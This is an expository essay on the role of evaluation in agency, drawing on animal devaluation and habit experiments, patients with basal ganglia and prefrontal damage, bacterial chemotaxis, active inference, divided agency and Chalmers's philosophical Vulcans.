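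Rats that had come to reject the pellets they used to work for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to reject the free pellets. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The lever was absent when the rats felt sick, so they couldn't have associated it with nausea. And because no pellets came during the test, the rats couldn't discover that pressing produced something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets, and that these pellets are now bad.

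If a rat passes the test, its pressing depends on how it evaluates the outcome now. It is like the traveller who avoids a road because it leads to the sea, which he hates.

### When pressing becomes a habit

Earlier attempts at the experiment had all failed. They used interval schedules, on which food becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which each press has the same chance of producing a pellet. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules, matching them so that a press was equally likely to produce food on either. Devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

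Adams found in 1982 that the amount of training matters too. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets became associated with illness. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit.

Perez and Dickinson explain both results by what the rat experiences. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as many pellets, but on an interval schedule it may earn hardly any more. After long training, a rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less. With either an interval schedule or long training, the rat loses track of the relation between pressing and food. Dickinson had already concluded in 1985 that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on the training.

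Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In one experiment, rats on an interval schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after 20 sessions. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had free access to it before the test. Rats that can choose between two levers with different rewards also tend to stay sensitive. The type of reward can matter too. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that worked for sugar solution became insensitive, while rats that worked for grain pellets did not.

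### What a habit lacks

A rat that presses a lever out of habit still evaluates food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating sugar pellets ate far fewer of them than healthy rats did. When the levers delivered no food, both groups pressed equally often, but when pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less. They evaluated the pellets as bad throughout, but this affected their pressing only when the pellets reappeared.

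Whether the habit still involves an older evaluation depends on whether training left the rat with a stored value or only a direct link from stimulus to response. If the rat has stored a value for pressing the lever, for example 0.8, illness changes the value of the pellets, but the 0.8 changes only when the rat presses the lever and experiences the result. If the rat has only a link between the sight of the cage and the movement of pressing, as the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed, its pressing now involves no evaluation of one outcome as better than another.

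The devaluation test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the rat would keep pressing either way. Giving the rat a choice between two levers might. Suppose it has pressed one lever 500 times for a small reward and a second lever 100 times for a large one. If it uses stored values, it should prefer the lever that gave the larger reward. If its habits depend only on repetition, as some researchers have proposed, it should prefer the lever it has pressed more often.

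One press can also be partly a habit. In Perez and Dickinson's model, the overall tendency to press depends on

*I* × *g* + *h*

where *g* is the strength of the goal-directed tendency and *h* the strength of the habit. *I* is 1 while the rat wants the pellets and 0 once it doesn't. In their simulations, *g* reaches about 0.4 by the third session on a ratio schedule and stays near 0 on an interval schedule. If *h* were 0.3 on both, devaluation would reduce the total from 0.7 to 0.3 in the ratio-trained rats and leave it at 0.3 in the others. Perez and Dickinson add the two tendencies together because of a detail in the 1983 experiment. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats didn't stop pressing but pressed about as much as the interval-trained rats.

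### A test for belief and desire

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal's action is intentional. The action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can check for the desire with the devaluation test, and for the belief by changing what the action causes.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that failed the belief test. A visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenter then arranged for pecking to cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and eventually stopped. The signal then came before food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The pigeon did evaluate, since the signal attracted it only when food followed, but it seems to have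 lacked any belief about what pecking did.

An animal can also fail a test because the experimenter has misjudged what it wants. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to press for sugar solution, then tested them when they were thirsty. The rats changed how much they pressed only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. A rat evidently has to learn how good the drink is in that state. So even the evaluation behind goal-directed pressing can be out of date, because it reflects the rat's past experience of the drink and not just what its body now needs.

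Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can show that an action is unintentional, and that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson accept that single experiments are not decisive, but reply that evolution makes even mindless behaviour look sensible in the conditions it evolved for. A sunflower, for example, turns towards the sun as if it wanted light. Only unusual arrangements, like the one in which pecking cancels food, can show whether an animal is acting on its own beliefs and desires or behaving in a way that evolution has fitted to its surroundings.

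This is a good defence of the tests, but they still don't test for evaluation in general. A rat that presses because it has stored a value of 0.8 for pressing would still have an evaluative component, even though it would fail the desire criterion because it no longer responds to the value of the pellets.

### Habits in people

For years, only one experiment had shown that longer training gives people habits of this kind. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for crisps and chocolates, some for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

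De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the wires from one wrist. On average, the students responded 74 per cent less to the signal for that wrist and only 2 per cent less to the other signal, and the extra practice made no significant difference.

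Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment without the scanner. In New York, people who trained for one day made an average of 1,897 presses, and those who trained for three days made 8,642. Both groups showed a similar drop in pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of, compared with the other snack. The Amsterdam version had the same result, although its three-day group averaged 11,407 presses. Those participants were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. An action can apparently feel automatic and still depend on what the person wants.

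Later replications by other groups also found no effect of training, but most of their participants, including those with only one day of practice, kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to be tired of. The researchers suggested that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money as the reward and devalued one outcome by making participants lose money for it. Most of the 107 participants responded to the change, and training again made no difference. Those who didn't respond were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the earlier replications, too, people whose appetite had fallen less appeared more habitual. Many people who seemed to act without evaluating the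 outcome were probably still pursuing something they valued.

The other standard test reverses the effect of responding, so that pressing prevents the reward, as in the pigeon's case. It has had similar trouble, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

People do form habits, but these are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that reveals inflexible responses in about an hour. In another type of experiment, people respond out of habit when they have to answer very quickly, but the same people give the response that suits their goal when they have longer to prepare,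 so they do evaluate, but too slowly to affect the hurried response. De Wit and colleagues describe a study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Those people could presumably tell that the popcorn was stale, but in the cinema this had less effect on whether they ate it.

### Patients who do nothing unless asked

Habits are acts that continue after their outcome has lost its value. Some patients with brain damage have the opposite problem: they fail to act even when an outcome would plainly be good for them. In the 1980s, French neurologists described people who sat for hours doing nothing but performed well when someone told them what to do. Patients with this condition, now called auto-activation deficit, have damage to the striatum or the pallidum on both sides of the brain. These structures are part of the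 basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain.

One patient was a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she lay down under a parasol on the beach and got badly sunburned because she didn't move when the shade did. A second patient, a university professor, could sit silently in front of his doctor for long periods, then answer a question briefly and correctly. When his doctor asked what he had been thinking about, he said he had been thinking of nothing. He didn't seem sad, bored or anxious.

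One explanation is that nothing matters to these patients, so they have no reason to do anything. Another is that things still matter to them but no longer move them to act. To separate these explanations, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared 13 patients who had the condition with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip with different amounts of force on instruction. In the other, they could win money based on how hard they squeezed and how much was at stake. The experimenters also measured how well the participants' skin conducted electricity, which increases slightly with emotional arousal.

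Healthy people squeeze harder when more money is at stake, even when they can't report the amount, according to *How the brain translates money into force*. In a study by Schmidt and colleagues, patients with Parkinson's disease also adjusted their force to the money, but patients with auto-activation deficit did not. The two groups did not differ in how hard they squeezed on instruction or in their skin responses to the money. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage in auto-activation deficit disconnects movement from the evaluation of possible rewards. If they are right, these patients still register that more money is better and lack only the link from that evaluation to movement.

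But the skin responses are weak evidence that evaluation is intact. They measure arousal, and a large sum could startle someone who didn't want it. Failing to find a difference between two groups of 13 doesn't show that there is none, and people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic themselves. Some patients also seem to have lost more than the link between evaluation and action. A retired policeman with similar damage never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his favourites. Someone whose evaluations were intact but disconnected from action should still enjoy some dishes more than others.

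Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, treats motivation as a separate function that connects emotion with action. This view fits the handgrip experiment well, but the policeman's ability to evaluate may also have been damaged.

### Patients who choose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. They still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about money, work and other people. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, he describes offering one of them a choice of two appointment dates. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, such as other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

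This is close to the indifferent being at the crossroads. Damasio explains it with the somatic marker hypothesis. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, people come to associate kinds of situation with bodily changes, and similar situations later trigger a disposition towards the same emotion, commonly called a gut feeling. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores these associations. A patient without them can list the consequences of an option but doesn't feel drawn to it or warned off it.

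Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game. Players pick cards from four decks. Every card wins them money, but some also carry a loss. Two of the decks pay $100 per card but lose an average of $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 per card but lose an average of $250, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones.

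In a 1997 experiment, the team also measured skin responses and sometimes stopped the game to ask players what they knew. Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to show a skin response just before picking from one. The patients never developed this response, and three of them still chose from the bad decks after working out which ones they were.

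The patients could still evaluate some things. Earlier work by the same team had found that their skin responded after they won or lost money. On Damasio's account, they didn't evaluate a deck before choosing it. The three who could identify the bad decks correctly believed that the other decks were better, but this belief didn't determine what they did.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this account in 2004. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains, they thought Bechara's questions were too vague to reveal what players knew, so they asked healthy players to rate each deck, give their reasons and estimate its average wins and losses. The players usually knew enough to choose well by the time they started doing so. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* also found that good choices followed knowledge of the decks, not a difference in skin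 responses. If healthy players know which decks are better, their success doesn't show that an unconscious bodily signal guided them.

This objection weakens the case for somatic markers, but it doesn't explain why the patients chose badly. The order of the cards might explain that. The bad decks pay well at first and their big losses come later, so a player has to give up a good first impression. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. They could evaluate the decks but were slow to change their evaluations. On this explanation, they resemble a rat that keeps pressing the lever because it still has an old value for it.

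*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues, against Damasio's theory, that the bodily response comes after the brain has evaluated the rewards and punishments involved. If so, the body might pass an evaluation on to the processes involved in choosing, but the evaluation would start in the brain.

### Is a habitual act the act of an agent?

Davidson would have trouble counting a habitual press as an intentional action, since no desire for the pellet causes it. The press fails Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion for the same reason. A past desire for pellets helps explain the press, but only as a structuring cause, like the manufacturer's preference for rooms at 20 degrees.

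Frankfurt's account counts more of this behaviour as action. A rat that misses the lever with its paw can reach again, so it guides the movement towards the lever, even though it doesn't guide it towards food. It also presses less once the unwanted pellets reappear, which makes it a little like Frankfurt's coasting driver. Similarly, someone who moved house last week may drive to the old address out of habit and turn round when she notices. Taking the wrong turning was still something she did, and it makes sense to blame her for being late.

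The animals and people with these habits still evaluate many other things. The rat refuses the pellets when it finds them, and the driver wants to get home. The experiments therefore show that an agent can perform an act without evaluating its outcome at the time, but not that something could be an agent if all its behaviour were like that. A creature with only fixed links from stimulus to movement would resemble the strip thermostat, and whether it counts as an agent would depend on whether earlier evaluation, by evolution or by training, is enough.

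### Borrowed evaluation

Patients with auto-activation deficit act well when someone else tells them what to do. One could say that they use the other person's evaluation. When a doctor asks a patient to squeeze hard, the doctor has decided that the patient should do so, much as the owner of an electronic thermostat decides on 20 degrees. Damasio's patient could also be said to have adopted someone else's preference for the second date.

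But the doctor supplies only the target force. To produce it, the patient has to notice when his grip is too weak and tighten it, and he has to treat hitting the target as better than missing it. He also has to be disposed to do what the doctor asks, perhaps out of a habit of obeying or because he cares a little about being helpful or getting the test over with.

Ordinary people also adopt other people's standards, as Roughley's cleaners do with the office bin. But cleaners can also refuse, ask for more pay or look for another job. The professor did some of his teaching out of routine. He said he did things only because he ought to, which sounds more like a standard he had made his own than an order he was obeying.

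The patient's good performance on instruction doesn't show how much of the evaluation is his own. It would help to know what he does when an instruction is pointless or against his interests. If he would squeeze until his hand hurt and carry on until someone told him to stop, he is relying on the instruction for nearly all of the evaluation. If he would object, or ease his grip when the doctor looked away, he has some preferences of his own, even if they rarely lead him to act unprompted.

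## Must the three jobs be done by separate parts?

If Schmidt and colleagues are right about the handgrip patients, damage can disconnect evaluation from action in the human brain, so the two depend on partly separate structures. In simpler creatures, a single state may register how things are, favour one outcome over another and set off the response.

### States that describe and direct

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the call both describes ("here's food now") and directs ("come here now and eat"). She named such representations after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

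Her argument starts from the call's function. Roughly, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hens still make food calls because earlier calls brought chicks to food, so the call's function is to bring chicks to food. It can do this only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes the world, truly or falsely.

A chick could get the same result with a belief that there is food by the hen and a separate desire to eat, but it would then also need a way to combine the two. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to movement, so that the chick goes wherever the hen finds food. She therefore considers these states more primitive than beliefs and desires, not a mixture of the two. Storing a fact that has no immediate use, or a goal one doesn't yet know how to reach, is a more advanced ability.

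She suggests that human intentions may work this way too. Someone who intends to spend Friday in Leeds buys a ticket and tells a friend that they will be away. One state can both direct the journey and describe where they will be on Friday, and it would be wasteful for the brain to keep a second copy.

### How a bacterium turns round

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by brief tumbles that leave it facing a new direction. It is too small to compare the food concentration at its front and back while swimming so, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains, it compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. This kind of movement towards or away from chemicals is called chemotaxis.

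*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* sets out the steps. When receptors in the cell's membrane bind an attractant, such as a nutrient, they suppress an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA passes phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motor that turns the bacterium's tail-like flagella. There it makes the motor more likely to reverse, which causes a tumble. Another enzyme soon removes the phosphate from CheY.

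When the bacterium swims away from food, fewer molecules bind to its receptors, CheA becomes more active, more CheY carrying phosphate reaches the motor, and the bacterium tumbles sooner. If it happens to set off towards food, the reverse occurs and the run lasts longer. The bacterium reaches the food without steering, because its runs towards the food are longer than its runs away from it.

Meanwhile, a slower process adjusts the receptors to the new concentration by adding or removing methyl groups. According to *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming*, this adjustment keeps the receptors responsive to further changes. It also gives the bacterium the short memory of recent conditions that it needs for the comparison.

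A rise in CheY with phosphate therefore both indicates that conditions are getting worse and makes the bacterium turn. By the shopping-list test, this signal is like both the detective's list and the shopper's. It matches conditions as the detective's list does, falling if a biologist adds food. It also guides action like the shopper's list, because while conditions are getting worse it keeps the bacterium turning until the bacterium finds a better direction.

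The bacterium has separate parts for perception (its receptors) and action (its motor), but not for evaluation. The way its parts are connected fills that role. Food counts as better than no food because binding an attractant suppresses CheA, whereas binding a repellent makes CheA more active. Reversing these effects would make the bacterium swim away from food, just as the thermostat with the reversed rule drives a room away from 20 degrees.

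The bacterium's chemical signal may not represent anything. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state which directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A honeybee's dance meets this condition, because the bees that follow it adjust their flight to the wind and still reach the nectar. A nerve cell that can only make a muscle contract is just a trigger. The chemical signal seems to be a trigger too, since it can only reverse the motor. But the bacterium could still have an evaluative component, because a trigger can make one outcome count for more than another.

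Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if functions of this kind determine what states represent, then every representation is pushmi-pullyu, including ordinary beliefs. That would undermine the contrast between simple states and more advanced ones. But the contrast might survive on other grounds, since a chick that runs straight to the call still works differently from one that has to combine a belief with a desire.

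### Can one human state be both belief and desire?

Some philosophers think that people have single mental states that both represent the world and motivate action. Others have nicknamed these states "besires". For example, a kind person's awareness that a friend is in trouble might both represent the friend's situation and, without any further desire, move her to help.

Humeans such as Smith and Sinhababu object that someone else could see the same trouble and not be moved. A defender can answer that the unmoved person doesn't see the trouble in the same way. That answer is hard to test, because every failure to be moved then becomes evidence that the person didn't see it that way.

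*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) gives further reasons to distinguish states that describe from states that motivate. A smoker may want a cigarette while believing that she has no reason to smoke. If her desire represented smoking as something she had reason to do, she would be contradicting herself, but she seems only to be tempted. People also sometimes want to do things they see no good in, such as watching a film because it is bad. These examples show that many desires don't describe anything. They don't rule out a state that both describes and motivates, and the paper claims only that such states are unlikely.

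The same paper considers a fire brigade. An alarm both informs the brigade of a fire and sends it out. If the brigade had a belief about the fire and a separate desire to put fires out, the two might fail to combine, and the paper argues that this can't happen with an aim so central to being a fire brigade. So if companies and other organised groups had minds, some of their states would have to do both jobs. Since the paper rejects such states, it concludes that these groups have no mental states of their own. But firefighters on strike can hear the alarm and stay in the station, and they are still a fire brigade. A belief and a standing aim seem enough to explain why they go out on other days.

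Lewis's theorem rules out only an exact match between desires and beliefs about what is good, so it doesn't settle whether the three jobs need separate parts. Smith objects that a state can't have both directions of fit towards the same thing, but this doesn't affect the hen's call, which describes where the food is and directs where the chick goes. It is a better objection to intentions, which describe and direct the same event. If the train to Leeds is cancelled, the woman may look for a bus but stop telling people that she will definitely be away. She has then kept her plan but dropped her forecast, which suggests two states, or at least one state that she can use in two ways.

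### When separate parts pay

A cockroach runs when wind-sensitive hairs at its rear end detect a gust of air. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, takes this example from Sterelny, who calls such a mechanism a detection system. The cockroach's system works because predators cause enough of the gusts. When cues are this reliable, separate beliefs and desires would use energy and bring little benefit. But an animal does better if it can combine several cues and respond in more than one way when cues are ambiguous or other animals send false signals. Sterelny thinks belief began with states that made both possible.

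Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, emphasises efficiency instead. An animal that hides when it sees, smells or hears a predator needs three reflexes if each cue triggers hiding directly. If all three cues lead to one internal state that stands for a predator, the animal needs only one connection from that state to hiding. Schulz argues that representing goals is even more efficient, because the animal can then compute what to do instead of relying on a table of responses.

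The saving can be large. Suppose an animal can be in any of 20 situations and has five needs (food, water, warmth, rest and safety), each at one of three levels. The needs can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways, so a rule for every combination in every situation would take 20 × 243 = 4,860 rules. Predicting how each of the animal's four actions would affect each need in each situation would take 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 entries. The animal would then weight each effect by how pressing the need is.

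| What the animal stores | Five needs | Six needs |
|---|---|---|
| An action for every combination | 4,860 | 14,580 |
| Predicted effects, plus a weighting of needs | 400 | 480 |

A sixth need triples the number of rules but adds only 80 predictions, along with its own weights.

Suppose the animal is at a waterhole with a leopard nearby. It predicts that drinking would improve its water level by 2 and reduce its safety by 3, and that leaving would change neither. If both needs have a weight of 1, drinking scores 2 − 3 = −1 and leaving scores 0, so it leaves. If it is so thirsty that water has a weight of 3, the same predictions give drinking a score of 6 − 3 = 3, so it drinks. If the waterhole dries up, the animal has to correct one prediction, whereas up to 243 rules might be wrong.

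The comparison somewhat favors separate parts, because it assumes that effects on different needs add together and ignores ways to shorten the rules. For example, an animal that always flees from a leopard needs one rule for that situation rather than 243.

The table gets shorter only when predictions about the world are separate from the weights of the needs, so having values is not enough. Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, because a learning system can attach values to actions in each situation without predicting what will follow. Sea slugs, for example, can learn from rewards, although researchers have found no sea slug behaviour that requires stored representations of the world. If the made-up animal stored a value for each of its four actions in all 4,860 combinations, it would need 19,440 values.

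Sterelny doubts that most animals need anything as elaborate as preferences. Signals inside a body are usually honest, so a fixed ranking of drives might be enough to decide what to do. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) replies that honest signals can still be hard to combine. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose, while the lips have almost none, so the brain can't determine from any single receptor whether the body needs warmth. A strict ranking also rules out compromise. If safety always came first, the animal at the waterhole would die of thirst rather than take the slightest risk.

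Spurrett adds that most bodies use the same parts for many purposes. A dog can't walk and scratch with the same leg at the same time. If one pushmi-pullyu state prompts walking and another prompts scratching, something has to determine which one controls the leg. This can happen without comparing values. In one kind of sea slug, a hormone released during egg-laying stops the mouth from moving, which keeps the slug from eating its own eggs. But comparing values lets an animal take more of the benefits and drawbacks into account.

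Computing values takes time and energy, and critics of representation such as Brooks worried that a central decision-maker would slow everything down. Spurrett answers that values don't have to be computed centrally. When monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them, activity in the brain circuits that control eye movements varied with how much juice or water each target was likely to bring. Evaluation was going on in circuits for action, so even an animal that computes values may not have a separate part for doing so.

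Schulz accepts that computing a response is usually slower than a reflex and takes more attention. He thinks it is worthwhile when the right response depends on many cues, the calculation is fairly easy and the environment often changes. These conditions hold for an ape choosing which coalition to join, but not for a cockroach in a gust of air. A reviewer of *Efficient Cognition*, Schulz's book on the subject, objects that reflexes don't involve storing or consulting a table. Each reflex uses some resources, but nobody has shown how to compare these with the resources a calculation uses. The same doubt applies to the figures of 4,860 and 400, which count entries rather than energy or time.

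### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes all three jobs in terms of prediction. An organism has a model that assigns a probability to each possible observation, and the less probable an observation is, the more surprising it is. The organism can reduce surprise by revising its model, which is perception, or by changing what it observes, which is action. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives little weight to signals that the arm is still down. Reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match the prediction. The prediction both describes the movement and directs it, much as an intention does on Millikan's account.

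The theory treats preferences as expectations too. An animal that wants food has a model in which finding food is probable. One can convert any set of rewards into expectations of this kind with the formula

P(o) = exp(r(o)/T) / Σ exp(r(o′)/T)

where r(o) is the reward for observing o, the sum covers all possible observations, and the temperature T determines how strongly rewards affect the probabilities. If food has a reward of 1, no food has a reward of 0 and T is 1, the "expected" probability of food is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

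The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), which is 0.31 for food and 1.31 for no food. The difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference in reward. Suppose one path leads to food with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. The average surprise is 0.41 on the better path and 1.11 on the other, and the gap of 0.7 equals the gap in expected reward. An animal that minimised average surprise would therefore choose as a reward-seeker would. The full theory also favours actions that bring information, so an animal that followed it might choose differently from a reward-seeker when there is something to learn.

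But by the shopping-list test, the 0.73 works like a desire, not a forecast. An animal in a desert might put its real chance of finding food today at 0.01, and lower it to 0.005 after another day without any. The 0.73 stays the same and keeps the animal searching. Changing it to 0.5 would make the animal indifferent to food without altering its forecasts. The conversion puts evaluation in the same mathematical form as prediction, but it doesn't remove it.

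Critics of the theory ask why an organism that wants to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues reply that human beings expect to be fed, warm and in company, so the hunger from a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. A creature adapted to caves might be content to stay. This reply works only if the expectation of food, like a desire, persists through days of hunger, when an ordinary forecast would weaken.

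Another reply is that organisms look for information, and a dark room soon has none left. Curiosity could explain why someone leaves the room, but not why she goes to the kitchen instead of counting the bricks outside, which would also give her information. The brain may still use the same machinery to predict and to evaluate, as the theory claims. But this is a claim about the brain's parts, and the mathematical conversion can't establish it.

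### Jobs divided between people or machines

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas consider the opposite arrangement, in which different systems supply different parts of one agent. They divide agency into goals, situational awareness, implementation capacity (the means to act) and planning capacity. The first three correspond roughly to evaluation, perception and action. Planning capacity turns a goal and a description of the situation into an action likely to achieve the goal. They accept that all four may be tangled together in a single person, but people already divide them up in various ways.

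| Helper | What the helper supplies | What the client supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | Planning | Goals, awareness and action |
| Management consultant | Awareness and planning | Goals and action |
| Employee building a website to a brief | Action, with enough awareness and planning for the task | Goals and the choice of task |
| Executor of a will | Awareness, planning and action | Goals |

A publicly traded company can be divided in the same way. In their example, the company starts with the goal of maximising shareholder value, the board works out what would achieve it, and the company acts on the board's decision, for instance by appointing a chief executive. The board may get some information from employees or a recruitment firm.

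A goal in a company's founding documents does nothing until somebody uses it, just as the thermostat's stored 20 does nothing without its rule. If the directors secretly aimed to enrich themselves, the documents would stay the same, but a different standard would determine what the company did. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this the problem of ulterior motives. They think planning without such motives is possible in principle, since a homeowner can work out how a burglar would break in without wanting to burgle anyone. She still has to rank the back window above the front door as a way in, but she can use an imaginary burglar's standard to do it. But they warn that it may be hard to build a powerful planner with no goals of its own.

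Dividing the jobs also makes each part depend on messages from the others. The goal determines which facts are worth finding out, so a doctor may order different tests for a patient who wants to run marathons and one who only wants to climb the stairs. If she doesn't know the patient's goal, she may collect the wrong facts however good she is at diagnosis. The executor of a will has a harder problem, because the person who set the goals can no longer answer questions. If a house left in the will has burned down and the will doesn't mention the insurance money, the executor has to work out what that person would have wanted or use another standard, such as the law's.

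## Does evaluation have to be felt?

An executor can carry out a will without feeling anything about who inherits the house. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers imagines conscious beings he calls "philosophical Vulcans." They see, hear, think and experience themselves acting, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. A philosophical Vulcan may still want to advance science or help its neighbours, and it pursues these goals because it judges them important.

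If Chalmers's description of Vulcans makes sense, evaluation doesn't require feeling. That would leave open whether every agent has to evaluate, because Vulcans do evaluate. It would also leave open whether Vulcans matter morally, because a being might rank outcomes well without anyone having moral obligations to it.

### Could anything matter to a Vulcan?

One might argue that Vulcans are impossible because every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. Chalmers answers that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that a scale running from negative to positive should have a neutral point. Some real people partly resemble Vulcans. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain, also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, thinks human thought is full of feelings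 such as curiosity and mental effort, but doubts that anyone can show that all sophisticated thought must involve feelings.

A conscious being without feelings might never do anything. In a lecture Chalmers quotes, Immanuel Kant concluded that if rational beings felt no pleasure or displeasure, "everything would be the same to them", however much they knew. The indifferent being at the crossroads has no preference either, but that is because it gives every destination a value of 0, which is different from feeling nothing about them.

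Suppose a Vulcan chemist values a new vaccine above anything else her work could produce, and has to choose between two experiments. She runs the one more likely to lead to a vaccine, and if it fails, she tries something else. She gives having the vaccine more weight than not having it when she decides what to do, so she has an evaluative component regardless of what she feels.

Chalmers also appeals to neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and hold that separate brain systems produce them, so each can occur without the other. This is good evidence that a particular motive can lack feeling, but weaker evidence that a creature with no capacity for feeling could have motives, because the animals studied have both systems.

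The chemist pursues the vaccine because she judges it worth having, so she also needs some concept of the good. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that such judgements don't require emotion. On Allan Gibbard's theory, for example, judging an act rational means accepting norms that permit it. To accept a norm is, roughly, to tend to follow it and to be ready to defend it sincerely in discussion, and a Vulcan could do both. The chemist's judgement need not be an emotion even if emotions are judgements about value, as other philosophers hold. They count only certain judgements as emotions, such as hasty and dogmatic ones, and hers can be calm.

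She would also need some way to find out what is good. Mogensen mentions perception, intuition and other people's testimony as possible sources. She could learn from her patients' testimony that pain is bad, but her knowledge would depend on beings who feel pain.

### Radioman's reasons

Some philosophers would say that the chemist doesn't really want the vaccine. Smithies and Weiss argue for this kind of view in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman, the man in May's discussion, turns on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so and gets no pleasure from it. His behaviour isn't a reflex, because he would go into a room if he believed there was a radio inside, but not if he believed it was wired to explosives. Quinn thinks Radioman's disposition explains what he does without making it sensible.

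Smithies and Weiss support this verdict with the principle that someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to conclude on reflection that she has one. If Radioman asks himself why he keeps turning on radios, he finds nothing that counts in favour of doing so. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and his tendency to do something isn't a point in its favour. If he felt attracted to turning on radios, he would find that feeling when he reflected, and it would present the act in a positive light.

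They then argue about basic desires, which don't rest on any further belief or desire:

- A basic desire gives a person a reason to act without needing the support of other reasons.
- Only feelings of attraction or aversion, and dispositions to have them, can do this.
- So basic desires are feelings of attraction or aversion, or dispositions to have them.

The argument includes dispositions because desires last longer than feelings. A woman deep in conversation at a salad bar has a reason to leave out the tomatoes if the thought of eating one would revolt her, even though she isn't thinking about it.

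Smithies and Weiss defend the claim about feelings by ruling out the alternatives. Radioman's case is meant to rule out bare dispositions to act. Seeing that someone is suffering without feeling anything about it doesn't by itself favour helping over walking on. A belief that helping is good does favour helping, but it provides a reason only if the person has grounds for it, and then the reason comes from those grounds. A person also doesn't need such a belief to have a reason to help. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in.

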